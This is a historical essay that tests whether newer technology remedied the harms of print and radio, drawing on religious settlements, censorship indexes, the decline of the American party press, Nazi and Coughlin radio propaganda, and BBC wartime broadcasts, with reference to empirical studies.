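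Before the war, each side thought the other was the thief, so they could not agree on who was attacking whom. After 1648, anyone who seized a church that somebody else had held on 1 January 1624 was plainly breaking the treaty. In Buterin's terms, the negotiators turned a problem of info defence into something closer to cyber defence by setting a date on which parish records and witnesses could confirm who held each church.

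The settlement left many people out. It recognised Calvinists but tolerated no faith beyond the three it named. The Habsburgs kept most of their lands outside its protections, and the treaty still allowed rulers to order some dissenters to emigrate. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg began expelling about 20,000 Protestants. But other rulers protested through the diet instead of sending armies, and German states never again fought a general war over religion.

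### Exhaustion, newspapers and the post

Exhaustion is the main rival explanation for the peace. The treaty with France, as translated in Masaryk University's *Treaty of Westphalia*, opens with a lament for the "Desolation of several Provinces". Such language was conventional, but the ruin was real, and rulers were running out of money and soldiers. Exhaustion is a good explanation for why they negotiated in the 1640s. It explains less well why the peace lasted, since German towns recovered over the following decades and their rulers could have resumed the quarrel. Exhaustion also did not produce peace everywhere, since France and Spain kept fighting each other until 1659. Most likely, exhaustion led the rulers to negotiate, and the rules then gave them a way to handle disputes once they were able to fight again.

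The best candidate for a successor technology is the newspaper. Johann Carolus, who sold handwritten newsletters in Strasbourg, began printing his weekly news in 1605, and printers in other German towns soon copied him. They depended on the postal network, which regularly brought them letters with new material to print each week. The Empire's worst war broke out thirteen years after Carolus began printing, although the decades after 1605 should have been more peaceful than those before if better information had calmed religious hatred.

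The war had other causes, so the dates do not prove that newspapers made things worse, but they are not evidence that newspapers helped either. Printed news often served as propaganda. When the emperor's army sacked the Protestant city of Magdeburg in 1631 and killed most of its inhabitants, printers issued hundreds of pamphlets and illustrated sheets about it. Protestant writers used the massacre to recruit support, while some Catholic writers celebrated it as a just punishment.

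The post is more likely to have helped. The delegates worked in Münster and Osnabrück, about fifty kilometres apart, and for five years they wrote home for instructions while the war continued. Slower letters would have made a congress of that size much harder to run. Printers later sold copies of the treaties, so a lawyer in a small town could look up the clause he needed. But couriers also carried orders to armies, and the negotiators of 1555 had reached a lasting settlement before anyone printed a newspaper. The strong claim therefore fails for the religious wars, so far as print contributed to them. The German princes used a legal rule to achieve six decades of peace while the presses kept running, and no newer technology had yet appeared that could explain the peace.

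### What the censors achieved

The peacemakers placed some limits on what people could publish. The Osnabrück treaty, for example, required magistrates to forbid attacks on the settlement in sermons or writing. The Catholic Church had gone much further in 1515, when Pope Leo X banned the publication of any book without the Church's approval. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) treats this ban as an attempt to control what the presses produced, because no one could control so many presses directly. The ban did not stop Luther's theses from spreading in 1517.

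From the 1540s, Catholic authorities issued indexes of banned books and authors. The University of Paris published one in 1544, and Pope Paul IV published the first Roman Index of Forbidden Books in 1559. The Roman Index condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion, but the Church banned them because their authors had left the Catholic faith.

Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, tested whether the lists worked. They matched the names of 2,118 banned authors to a catalogue of some 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650, and compared how often printers published banned and unbanned authors before and after each list appeared. Before the Paris list of 1544, a author it would ban had a 2.3 per cent chance of being printed in a given decade in any one city within 500 kilometres of Paris. The list cut that chance by about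 1.5 percentage points, or roughly two thirds, compared with other authors. The chances for the two groups had been changing in much the same way before the list, so a general loss of interest in older writers is unlikely to explain the drop.

The lists were less effective against Protestants, whom the Church feared most. The Paris list had less effect outside France, and some of the forbidden trade seems to have moved to Lyon and Holland, where the Paris theologians could not easily enforce their rules. Presses as far south as northern Italy had once printed Luther's books, but that printing shifted towards Protestant territories. Becker and colleagues found that the later lists made almost no difference to how often printers published banned Protestants compared with other Protestants. The lists from Rome and Parma mainly reduced the printing of banned authors who were not Protestants.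 The Church thus displaced much of the Protestant printing and suppressed some dissent among its own members. It had been publishing indexes for more than half a century when the Thirty Years' War began.

Censorship also did harm. Most of the lists made printers who had published banned authors somewhat more likely to stop printing. In Catholic parts of Germany, cities that printed more forbidden books attracted more people who later earned entries in a German biographical dictionary. No such relationship existed in Protestant cities. The relationship in Catholic cities is only a correlation, and a lively city may have attracted both scholars and daring printers.

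Scholarship in Italy declined sharply in these years. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) used modern library catalogues to count the publications, including later editions, of scholars at Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750. The median Italian scholar with any surviving work had 93 publications in 1470 to 1539 but 27 in 1680 to 1749. For Europe as a whole, the median hardly changed, going from 53 to 51.

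To estimate how much of the decline was due to censorship, they built a mathematical model in which each generation of authors draws ideas from the previous generation's books. In the model, banning a book removes ideas that later authors might have used and leads able people to work on safer subjects. Banning 18 per cent of unorthodox books reduced the share of unorthodox authors from 52 to 29 per cent. Without censorship, average output per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher, and the movement of talent into safer work accounts for half of that effect. By comparison, output would have been 12 per cent higher if Italian incomes had not fallen. These figures are based on the logarithm of output, which reduces the influence of a few very prolific writers, so 43 per cent higher output does not mean exactly 43 per cent more books.

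The estimate depends on a simulated Italy without censors, so it could overstate the damage from censorship if the model leaves out other causes of decline. It is still plausible that censorship contributed to the decline, because the authors the Church censored in the sixteenth century were on average much more productive than those it left alone. The bans therefore fell heavily on the people later scholars could have learned most from.

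*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) treats the Index as an early example of a recurring mistake, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it and pass special laws that mostly protect those in power. Dickinson would rather rely on general laws that predate the technology, such as those against fraud and defamation. The argument works well against the Index but badly against Westphalia, which was also a new set of rules written for a particular crisis. But Westphalia mainly restricted what rulers could do to each other's churches, whereas the Index restricted what everybody could read.

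### Who made print reliable?

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein gave printing itself most of the credit for making books more accurate, which neither the peace treaties nor the Index had done. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), she argued that manuscripts tended to get worse over time, because each scribe copied the last one's mistakes and added new ones. A printer could give hundreds of readers the same page, a stability Eisenstein called "typographical fixity". An astronomer in Kraków and another in Paris could then find the same error in the same table and report it to the publisher, who could correct the next edition. After the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius published his atlas in 1570, for example, readers sent him corrections and better maps, which he included in later editions.

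Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early readers did not find printed books nearly so dependable. Printers often corrected mistakes in the middle of a run and then bound the corrected and uncorrected sheets together, so copies of a single edition could differ. Piracy was also common. Within months of Galileo's first report on his telescope in 1610, a Frankfurt printer reissued it without permission and with crude copies of his pictures of the Moon. Johns argued that people achieved fixity by policing one another, and that readers had to judge a book by the people behind it. In London, they could look to the printer's reputation and to the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, whose register recorded who had the right to publish each title.

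A London Bible of 1631 supports both of them. The printers left the word "not" out of the seventh commandment, so it read "Thou shalt commit adultery." Because the copies were alike, the mistake was easy to identify and describe, as Eisenstein would expect. But the press had also reproduced the mistake many times, and the authorities had to fine the printers and call in the copies.

Eisenstein and Johns debated the matter in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. They disagreed partly because Eisenstein compared early printed books with manuscripts, while Johns compared them with the much more uniform books of later centuries. Print made it possible to build up corrections to a text over successive editions, which scribes could seldom do, but whether anyone did so depended on the publisher. Ortelius had a commercial reason to improve his atlas without a regulator forcing him to, whereas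 a pirate could make money without correcting anything. This evidence fits the weak claim better than the strong one, and the improvement came from using print more carefully rather than from a newer technology.

### Indexes, journals and the end of licensing

The best evidence for the technological optimist comes from Ann Blair's *Too Much to Know* (2010), a history of how scholars coped with more books than they could read. Conrad Gessner, a Swiss physician, complained of a harmful abundance of books and in 1545 published a bibliography that described thousands of them. Other compilers sold dictionaries and huge collections of quotations arranged by topic. Printers added alphabetical indexes and advertised them on title pages because buyers wanted them.

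These tools come close to a true technological fix. An index works for anyone who knows the alphabet and needs no enforcement. It also meets one of Sarewitz and Nelson's tests, since readers can easily tell whether it leads to the right page. But the main idea is older than print. Blair traces alphabetical indexes to the thirteenth century, when friars made them to find passages for sermons. Printing made such aids cheaper and more common.

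They also helped readers find information, which is a different problem from falsehood. An index leads to a false statement as quickly as to a true one, though it makes comparing what several authors say easier. According to The New York Review of Books, censors were using book lists too by the end of the sixteenth century, copying titles from the Frankfurt Book Fair's catalogue into the Index of Prohibited Books without reading the books.

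Scientific journals, which first appeared in 1665, did more to help readers decide what to believe. Denis de Sallo launched the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris that January, mostly to review new books. In March Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, started the *Philosophical Transactions*, which printed reports of observations and experiments. A journal gave a discovery a public date, and readers elsewhere could repeat the work or dispute it in a later issue. Much of what Oldenburg printed came from letters, so he depended on the rapid mail that Farrell and colleagues count among the foundations of formal science.

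He also depended on an institution. The Royal Society's council ordered some of its members to review each issue before the council licensed it for printing. This was far from modern peer review, and the Society did not set up a committee to vote on individual papers until 1752. But readers could tell from the Society's name that people with reputations to lose had looked at the work. De Sallo had less protection. His reviews offended powerful people, and the French authorities stopped his journal within three months, although it resumed the next year under another editor.

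The Society needed the power to license because English law still required official approval for books. The court of Star Chamber had long limited the number of printers and punished offenders with prison, fines and even mutilation, as Dickinson recounts. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, and printers produced pamphlets in large numbers. Civil war broke out the following year. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643, and a new act renewed it in 1662. In 1695 the House of Commons let the law lapse for good. Its members complained mainly about the Stationers' monopoly, delays to imported books and searches of private houses, and said almost nothing about the principle of a free press.

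Licensing ended in both 1641 and 1695, but war followed only the first time. In 1689 Parliament had allowed most Protestants outside the Church of England to worship in public and settled many of its disputes with the Crown. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that a country with a working religious settlement could tolerate an uncontrolled press.

Print also remained subject to law after the censor was removed. Writers and printers no longer needed approval before publication, but courts continued to punish libel, including attacks on the government. Piracy increased once the Stationers lost their legal monopoly, and Parliament responded with a statute in 1710 that gave authors a copyright for a limited time. Authors and their publishers could now sue people who reprinted their books without permission, which gave the policing Johns describes a firmer legal basis.

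Some publishers also tried to earn trust without any law requiring it. When London's first daily newspaper, the *Daily Courant*, appeared in 1702, its publisher promised to name the foreign paper each report came from and to leave out comment, so that readers could judge for themselves. Few rivals did the same. Political parties were already paying writers to attack their opponents, and for much of the next two centuries many newspapers depended on party money.

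## Cheap newspapers and the decline of the party press, 1830 to 1920

Political parties in the United States paid for newspapers in several ways. In the 1790s Thomas Jefferson, as secretary of state, put the editor Philip Freneau on his department's payroll while Freneau ran a paper that attacked Jefferson's opponents. Later politicians made loyal editors postmasters, and city councils paid friendly papers to print new laws. In return, editors defended the party's candidates and left out news that hurt them. By 1920 most big-city dailies called themselves independent. No law had required the change, and over the same decades new machines had greatly reduced the cost of a copy. This is one of the strongest examples from before the computer for the view that newer technology can fix the harms of information technology.

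### How cheap copies could replace party money

In 1833 Benjamin Day launched the *New York Sun* at one cent, when most dailies cost six. He sold it on the street and depended on advertisers. The historian Michael Schudson found that most of the penny papers that followed claimed political independence. But printers still used expensive paper made from rags. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin 2006) calculates that when the *New York Times* started in 1851, the paper for a four-page copy cost about one cent, the same as the cover price.

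Mills began making paper from wood pulp in 1867, and by 1910 newsprint cost about a fifth of its 1870 price, adjusted for inflation. By the 1890s steam-driven presses fed from a continuous roll could print and fold at least 24,000 twelve-page papers an hour. Per page, the machinery cost about a fifteenth of what it had a few decades earlier. In 1805 an editor in New Orleans admitted that without mail he hardly knew how to fill his paper. The telegraph made distant news easier to get, and from the late 1840s New York publishers shared the cost of telegraphed reports through the Associated Press. Daily sales nationwide rose from 2.6 million copies in 1870 to 33 million in 1920. Advertising grew from half of newspapers' income in 1880 to 64 per cent in 1910.

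Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin use a simple model to explain why this might have changed the news. In it, a newspaper owner has a story that embarrasses his party. Some readers will buy his paper whatever it contains, so they don't affect his decision. Another *C* readers will buy it only if it carries the story. If each copy brings in *a* and costs *c* to print, printing the story earns him an extra *C* × (*a* − *c*). He prints it if that is more than the party's favour is worth to him.

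In an invented example, printing a story that a party wants suppressed would attract 4,000 extra readers. Each copy brings in 3 cents and costs 2 cents, so those readers are worth 4,000 × 1 cent, or $40. The party will pay $60 to keep the story out, so the newspaper's owner suppresses it. Then cheaper paper and a faster press cut the cost of a copy to 1 cent. The same readers are now worth 4,000 × 2 cents, or $80, and he prints the story. Neither his motives nor the law has changed, so this is a technological fix in the strict sense.

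But other changes could produce the same result. If the city grew until 8,000 extra people wanted the story, they would be worth $80 to the owner even at the old cost. If a reform took away the party's printing contracts and left it only $30 to offer, the owner would print the story even if costs had not fallen and the city had not grown. American cities grew and reformers attacked patronage in the same decades that paper became cheap.

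The example also assumes that the party's offer stays at $60. A party may pay more to control a paper with more readers, and an offer of $100 would make the story disappear again. Cheap printing therefore favours independence only if readers' value to advertisers grows faster than their value to politicians.

### What changed between 1870 and 1920

Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin used newspaper directories to count the dailies in up to 150 large cities that called themselves independent.

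| | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent share of dailies | 11% | 30% | 35% | 34% | 45% | 62% |
| Independent share of copies sold | 26% | 53% | 51% | 42% | 52% | 73% |

These figures include papers that described themselves as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". Without them, the independent share of dailies in 1920 was 40 per cent. It was also easy for a paper to call itself independent. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* (Hirano and Snyder, 2024) quotes a writer who complained in 1928 that papers asked about their politics "invariably reply 'independent'".

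The language of the news is a better test. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin searched scanned newspapers, mostly from small towns, for words that editors used to attack or defend politicians. They compared each word's frequency with that of "January", a neutral word, to allow for changes in the amount of text. "Slander" and its variants appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and about a thirtieth as often by the 1920s. "Honest" fell by about half from the late nineteenth century. Books had dropped such language decades earlier, so a general change in taste does not easily explain the timing.

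They also compared how newspapers covered two scandals fifty years apart. In September 1872 the *New York Sun* published a letter suggesting that a congressman had used shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railway construction company, to buy the support of leading politicians. Nearly all of those named were Republicans. Of eight papers that backed the Republican president, four alluded to the letter that month without reporting it, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. One called the story a libel "invented by knaves" and "retailed by fools".

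In April 1922 news broke that the government had leased a naval oil reserve at Teapot Dome, Wyoming, to a private company. This time the papers rarely accused anyone of lying. But three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three more reported only one of the eight main facts. Party papers had become more polite but not much more willing to embarrass their own side. Readers were better informed mainly because most of them could now buy a paper that did not belong to a party.

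### Did the machines cause it?

The decline of the party press is more certain than technology's role in it. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin found that independent papers gained most in the cities that grew fastest, and that population growth could account for about a third of the increase in these papers' share of sales. They attribute much of the rest to falling costs and rising advertising, but they did not measure those effects separately. Comparing cities would not show the effect of cheaper paper, because paper prices fell everywhere at about the same time.

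The timing also fits the theory poorly. Newsprint kept getting cheaper between 1880 and 1900, yet the independents' share of sales fell from 53 to 42 per cent. They gained most in the 1870s, after the scandals of Ulysses Grant's presidency, and in the 1910s, when Progressive reformers were attacking the party machines. Cheap printing may have let newspapers afford independence well before political anger made it attractive.

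*Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova 2011) tested the effect of advertising more directly and found that papers were more likely to be independent where advertising paid better. The working-paper version (Petrova 2009) used records of 7,319 newspapers from the early 1880s. When the local advertising rate per reader rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the chance that a paper was independent rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The same was true of new papers, so the result was not due only to old papers changing their labels.

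Independent papers might have attracted better-paying advertisers, rather than higher advertising rates making papers independent. To test this, Petrova used local advertising rules in Massachusetts. Some towns restricted posters and billboards, which sent advertisers to the newspapers, and some restricted handing out papers and leaflets, which had the opposite effect. Towns had begun passing such rules after an outcry over a medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls, which had nothing to do with the Massachusetts press. Outside Boston, the same rise in advertising rates made independence 6 to 10 percentage points more likely. This is useful evidence about cause, but it rests on only 128 observations, and one version of the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

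Petrova also found that political incentives could outweigh advertising revenue. County seats had higher advertising rates than their neighbours but fewer independent papers, probably because county officials had printing contracts to award. New papers were more often partisan in the presidential election years of 1880 and 1884. Independent dailies outsold similar party dailies, but independent weeklies sold fewer copies than party weeklies. Most papers in the data were weeklies, so their owners cannot have chosen independence simply to win a larger audience.

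*Do Newspapers Serve the State?* (Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues, 2014) found that winning a state government between 1869 and 1928 had no detectable effect on the winning party's share of newspaper sales, even though the winners controlled contracts and jobs. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about two percentage points. The exception was the South after the Civil War, where the Democrats' return to power raised their papers' share by about ten points. Readers and advertisers there were poor, and few papers competed. Because laws against patronage were weak, the market seems to be what kept parties from buying the press elsewhere.

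But state patronage had no clear effect even in the early years, when nearly nine in ten big-city dailies belonged to a party. Federal and local money may have mattered more. Or many papers may have been partisan because their readers liked them that way. If so, the idea that machines freed editors from depending on political money explains only part of the change.

### Competition and invented news

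Independence from parties did not guarantee accuracy. In 1835 the *New York Sun*, the first successful penny paper, reported that an astronomer had seen winged people on the Moon. In the 1890s William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* and Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* competed for readers with crime, scandal and huge headlines. After the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898, the *Journal* reported within two days that an enemy had destroyed it. Nobody knew the cause, and investigators have disagreed ever since. On some days that year each paper sold about a million copies. Historians generally doubt that the two papers caused the war with Spain that followed, but they plainly profited from stories they could not support.

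Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin's model assumes that newspapers cannot fabricate stories. In the worked example, the 4,000 extra readers are worth $80 whether or not the story is true, and an invented story may cost less to produce. Competition discourages fabrication only if readers find out and care, as some did. Adolph Ochs had bought the struggling *New York Times* and promised sober news. He cut its price from three cents to one in October 1898, and its sales roughly tripled within a year. Cheap printing thus helped both accurate and sensational papers.

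Advertisers could also demand silence from the newspapers that depended on them, as parties had. Around 1900, makers of patent medicines, many of which were useless or dangerous, put a clause in their newspaper contracts cancelling the advertising if the state passed a law against their products. The clause gave publishers a reason to oppose such laws and to ignore the harm the medicines did. *Collier's*, a magazine that also depended on advertising, exposed the practice in 1905. The danger is greater when the advertiser is a government. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (2011) found that Argentina's four main newspapers gave official corruption less front-page space in months when the government bought more advertising.

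### Laws, schools and codes

Law also affected the price of a newspaper. *The Times* of London had used a steam press since 1814, but Britain taxed every newspaper copy, and no legal daily sold for a penny until Parliament abolished the tax in 1855. The United States had no such tax, so New Yorkers had a one-cent daily in 1833. The American government also carried newspapers by mail at low rates.

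Other American laws reduced what parties could offer. Congress opened its own printing office in 1861, which ended the federal contracts that had supported party papers in Washington. The civil service law of 1883 began to replace political appointments with examinations. In the worked example, such reforms would lower the party's $60. The studies have not separated the effect of these reforms from the effect of cheap paper.

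The market for readers also needed policing. Publishers exaggerated their sales to charge advertisers more, so in 1914 advertisers and publishers set up the Audit Bureau of Circulations to check the numbers. A 1912 law required papers that used the cheap postal rate to name their owners and label paid articles as advertisements. Libel law made publishers pay for some falsehoods. In 1903, Hearst's Chicago papers falsely reported that the sharpshooter Annie Oakley had stolen to pay for cocaine, and other papers picked up the story by telegraph. She sued 55 papers and won or settled almost every case. Libel law did not cover false stories that defamed no one, such as the New York Sun's 1835 reports of people on the Moon.

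The Associated Press combined the telegraph with a rule against comment. It sold the same telegraphed report to papers of every party, and its Washington agent, Lawrence Gobright, explained in 1862 that his instructions did not allow him to comment on the facts he sent. The telegraph made sharing reports worthwhile, but it could carry a partisan dispatch just as easily as a neutral one. The organisation wrote neutrally because it had to satisfy customers who disagreed with each other, and it made neutrality a duty for its reporters.

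Journalism schools and written codes of ethics came too late to explain the gains of the 1870s. The University of Missouri opened a journalism school in 1908, and Columbia University followed in 1912 with money from Pulitzer, who had come to regret some of the methods that made him rich. *The Problems of Journalism* (Rodgers, 2017) lists two decades of arguments about ethics in the trade paper *Editor & Publisher* before the American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted the first nationwide code in 1923. By then most big-city dailies already called themselves independent, so the code cannot have caused that change.

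Hirano and Snyder measured how much more space Republican papers gave to Republican meetings, candidates and victories than Democratic papers in the same state did. The gap was 26 percentage points in the late 1880s, 15 in the late 1910s and zero by the late 1970s, so at least half of the decline came after 1920. Population, voting patterns and the total amount of political coverage explained only part of the decline. Newspapers did not become less partisan faster in counties where more households bought radios or televisions, which is evidence against crediting those newer technologies. Loaded language faded earlier than unequal coverage, and Hirano and Snyder suggest professional standards as a possible reason, though they did not test this.

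The decline of the party press therefore supports the weak claim better than the strong one. Cheap printing and advertising probably helped free American newspapers from parties, starting before journalism had schools or a national code. But this happened in a country whose constitution already protected the press. As Petrova points out in a 2010 paper, printing has become cheaper and advertising more valuable over the past century, yet the press is still not free everywhere.

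The editors' code addressed problems the machines had not solved, but nobody enforced it. The code called partisanship in news columns "subversive of a fundamental principle of the profession", as quoted in Yarmouth Schools' *Student Publications*. An early test involved Frederick Bonfils, publisher of the *Denver Post*. Time reported a rival paper's allegation that he had extorted $250,000 from the oilman Harry Sinclair in 1924 by threatening to expose his dealings over Teapot Dome. The society debated whether to expel Bonfils and decided to rely on voluntary obedience. Governments could take a radio station off the air, but Bonfils needed no licence to publish, so the society could threaten him with little beyond expulsion.

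## Radio propaganda and the responses to it, 1920 to 1949

Regular radio programmes began in the United States in 1920 and in Germany in 1923. Unlike newspapers, radio stations that share a frequency drown each other out, so both governments soon took charge of who could broadcast. That power also gave officials some control over what people heard, which the two countries used very differently. Economists have since measured how broadcasts in both countries affected votes, so the evidence of radio's harm is better than most of the evidence about print.

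### German radio before and after January 1933

In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said that the Nazis' way of taking and using power would have been "inconceivable without the radio and the airplane". In *A Lesson From 1930s Germany*, the historian Heidi Tworek (2019) points out that aeroplanes helped the Nazis win support, because Hitler could fly to several rallies a day in 1932, while radio helped them keep power once they had it. She therefore reads the remark differently from the many people who quote it as proof that radio brought Hitler to power.

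Before 1933 the Nazis had little opportunity to broadcast. Hans Bredow, who developed radio policy in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, wanted to keep politics off the air and hoped that concerts and lectures would bring a divided country together. Private companies ran the first stations. When they began to carry some news in the mid-1920s, officials feared that the news might set off uprisings, and they tightened their supervision in 1926 and again in 1932. From 1929 the government also used the stations to put its own case to voters.

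In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) treated these changes as a natural experiment. They calculated signal strength across the country from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. Places with a stronger signal had more listeners, so the researchers compared changes in the Nazi vote between areas with good and poor reception, allowing for differences in population, economy and earlier voting. While the government controlled political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access to radio.

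Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party began broadcasting propaganda at once. The transmitters and receivers were largely the same ones that had carried the republic's news in December. By the election of 5 March, radio's effect had reversed, and it was winning votes for the Nazis. In the following months it also helped them recruit party members.

The March election was not fair. Stormtroopers were beating up opponents, and the police arrested thousands of Communists after a fire at the parliament building. This violence would distort the comparison only if it was worse where reception was better, which is possible because the transmitters stood near large cities. Controlling for the size and character of each place only partly solves this problem. The government's earlier broadcasts slowed the Nazis' rise but came nowhere near stopping it. The party's share of the national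 vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932.

Once the dictatorship was secure, radio propaganda led more people to commit antisemitic acts and to denounce Jews to the authorities, but its effect varied by place. Adena and colleagues compared places using historical evidence of local hostility to Jews, including massacres during the fourteenth-century Black Death. The broadcasts made people act on antisemitism where it had long been strong, but where it had been weak, people in places with good reception committed fewer antisemitic acts. An average for all of Germany would have hidden both results. Print may have worked in the same way during the witch trials.

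Improving radio without changing who controlled it therefore could not have solved the problem, and the Nazis' own improvements made it worse. In August 1933 they introduced the People's Receiver, which cost about half as much as comparable models. It was well engineered for its price, and it brought Goebbels a much larger audience.

### Did the republic build the Nazis' propaganda machine?

Bredow, whom the Nazis imprisoned, had centralised radio with his colleagues to protect democracy. Tworek argues that this unintentionally made the Nazi takeover easier, because the new government inherited a system in which officials already directed what stations broadcast. The government needed no new law and did not have to buy out any owners.

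Adena and colleagues found that state control of radio had the effect officials wanted for about three years, and then the opposite effect. Both effects came from the same power over content, so officials could not have had the first without risking the second. The republic also tried to restrain the press. Officials banned editions of newspapers 284 times between 1930 and 1932, including 99 bans on Nazi papers, but the bans had no measurable effect on what people read.

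Private ownership of radio might not have been safer. Alfred Hugenberg, a nationalist politician with a fortune from heavy industry, owned newspapers, a film company and a news agency whose contracts required its editors to promote nationalist politics. Small papers with no party allegiance often printed the agency's reports without realising how slanted they were. Hugenberg joined Hitler's first cabinet, and if he had owned the transmitters, he might well have put Hitler on the air years earlier. The Nazis also took over or closed the privately owned opposition press within months of taking power. They probably captured radio faster because it was centralised, but they would have captured it anyway.

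In *The Savior of the Nation?*, Tworek found surprising similarities between American, German and British radio policy in the 1920s, before political and cultural differences led the three countries to diverge. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) had a national monopoly and depended on the government for its charter, but Britain had no dictator to exploit this. Central control of radio is dangerous mostly when the wrong person gains it, and how likely that is depends on much besides radio.

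### Father Coughlin's campaign against Roosevelt

The most successful radio demagogue in the United States, Charles Coughlin, broadcast on private stations. Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began in 1926 with children's programmes and sermons, and turned to politics when the Great Depression began. By the mid-1930s about 30 million people listened to him every week. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 under the slogan "Roosevelt or Ruin", but by 1936 he was calling the president a liar controlled by bankers and communists, and he helped found a third party to run against him.

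Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, measured what these attacks did to Roosevelt's vote. Coughlin's stations stood mainly in or near northern cities with many Catholics, so a simple comparison of places with strong and weak signals would have mixed up his influence with the character of his audience. Wang therefore calculated two signals for each county. One was the strength that the county actually received, given the hills in the way. The other was the strength it would have received if the earth had been perfectly smooth. The calculation took this form:

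Roosevelt's vote share = β × actual signal + γ × smooth-earth signal + other characteristics of the county

The smooth-earth signal accounts for the transmitter's distance and power, so β measures only the effect of signal differences that arose by chance from the terrain. Wang compared counties only within the same state, left out the South, where Coughlin had no stations, and controlled for each county's own elevation and ruggedness.

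A rise of one standard deviation in Coughlin's actual signal cut Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about 2.4 percentage points, and most of those votes went to the Republicans. Several checks support attributing the loss to Coughlin. The signal did not predict how counties had voted from 1920 to 1932, and stations that carried other national programmes had no such effect. About three quarters of his 1936 stations had already carried him in 1933, when he was still praising Roosevelt, so he is unlikely to have chosen them to hurt the president. The effect was larger in counties with many Catholics.

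In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent that earlier researchers had found for the television channel Fox News. A persuasion rate is roughly the share of listeners or viewers who change their vote, among those who would otherwise have voted the other way. If 60 of every 100 listeners would have supported Roosevelt, a rate of 28 per cent means that about 17 of them did not. The 28 per cent figure is less secure than the 2.4 points, because nobody recorded how many people listened in each county. The best information is a 1938 Gallup poll that asked people to recall what they had listened to before the election.

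Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states, and Coughlin's party received about 2 per cent of the vote. The later effects of his broadcasts may have been worse. In 1938 and 1939 Coughlin attacked Jews openly, and his newspaper, *Social Justice*, serialised the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery describing a Jewish plot to rule the world. Cities where his signal was one standard deviation stronger were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Wang found this pattern only after the broadcasts had become more antisemitic, so it is unlikely that Coughlin had simply found an audience that already sympathised with the Nazis.

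### How Coughlin lost his audience

The first attempt to silence Coughlin did not keep him off the air. CBS started carrying his programme nationally in 1930 and dropped it a year later, when he refused to moderate his attacks. He then bought time from individual stations and built his own network, which had 33 stations by 1936.

The next attempt came from the industry as a whole. In November 1938, soon after mobs in Germany burned synagogues and killed Jews in the Kristallnacht pogrom, Coughlin told his listeners that the Jews were partly to blame for their own suffering. More than a thousand people wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licensed stations, to defend him or to demand action. The law did not allow the FCC to censor programmes, but in 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code that told stations not to sell time for the discussion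 of controversial issues. Many people believed the code was aimed at Coughlin. Almost no station would sell him time after that, and he was off the air in 1940.

The broadcasters' code probably worked better than the newspaper editors' code of 1923 because every station needed the government to renew its licence. Owners who tolerated a scandal risked stricter regulation, so they had a strong reason to police each other.

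Coughlin still had his newspaper, *Social Justice*. After the United States entered the war in December 1941, the government used the Espionage Act of 1917 to bar it from the mail. According to Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin*, Archbishop Edward Mooney ordered him on 1 May 1942 to stop everything except his parish work. Coughlin could have lost his priesthood if he refused, and he obeyed. The Church could have stopped him earlier, but Mooney's predecessor in Detroit, Michael Gallagher, had protected him until Gallagher's death in 1937.

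None of these steps involved a newer technology, and radio was as powerful in 1942 as in 1936, so the strong claim fails for Coughlin's broadcasts. But the institutions were better at stopping the broadcasts than at undoing their effect. Wang found that a stronger signal still reduced Roosevelt's vote share by about 3 percentage points in both 1940 and 1944, and that people in areas with a stronger signal bought fewer war bonds. Counties with higher literacy had been less affected from the start, so Wang suggested education as an extra protection.

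The broadcasters' code also did some harm. Stations used it to refuse time to trade unions, whose views automatically counted as controversial, while companies that advertised could buy as much time as they liked. In 1945, after a union complained about an Ohio station, the FCC ruled that flatly refusing to sell time for controversial subjects was against the public interest.

### Answering propaganda and jamming it

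During the Second World War, governments tried to counter hostile broadcasts with their own. The BBC broadcast to occupied Europe in dozens of languages. It reported British defeats as well as victories so that people would believe it. It also read out coded instructions to resistance groups, which sounded like nonsense to anyone else.

In *War of the Waves*, Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of BBC broadcasts in Italy. The signals from London reached Italy by bouncing off electrically charged layers high in the atmosphere. Sunspots alter those layers, so reception varied from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war. Using this variation, the researchers showed that BBC radio strongly increased political violence, as Italians fought the German occupiers and the Fascists. The broadcasts were important in coordinating the resistance but had no lasting role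 in turning the population against the regime.

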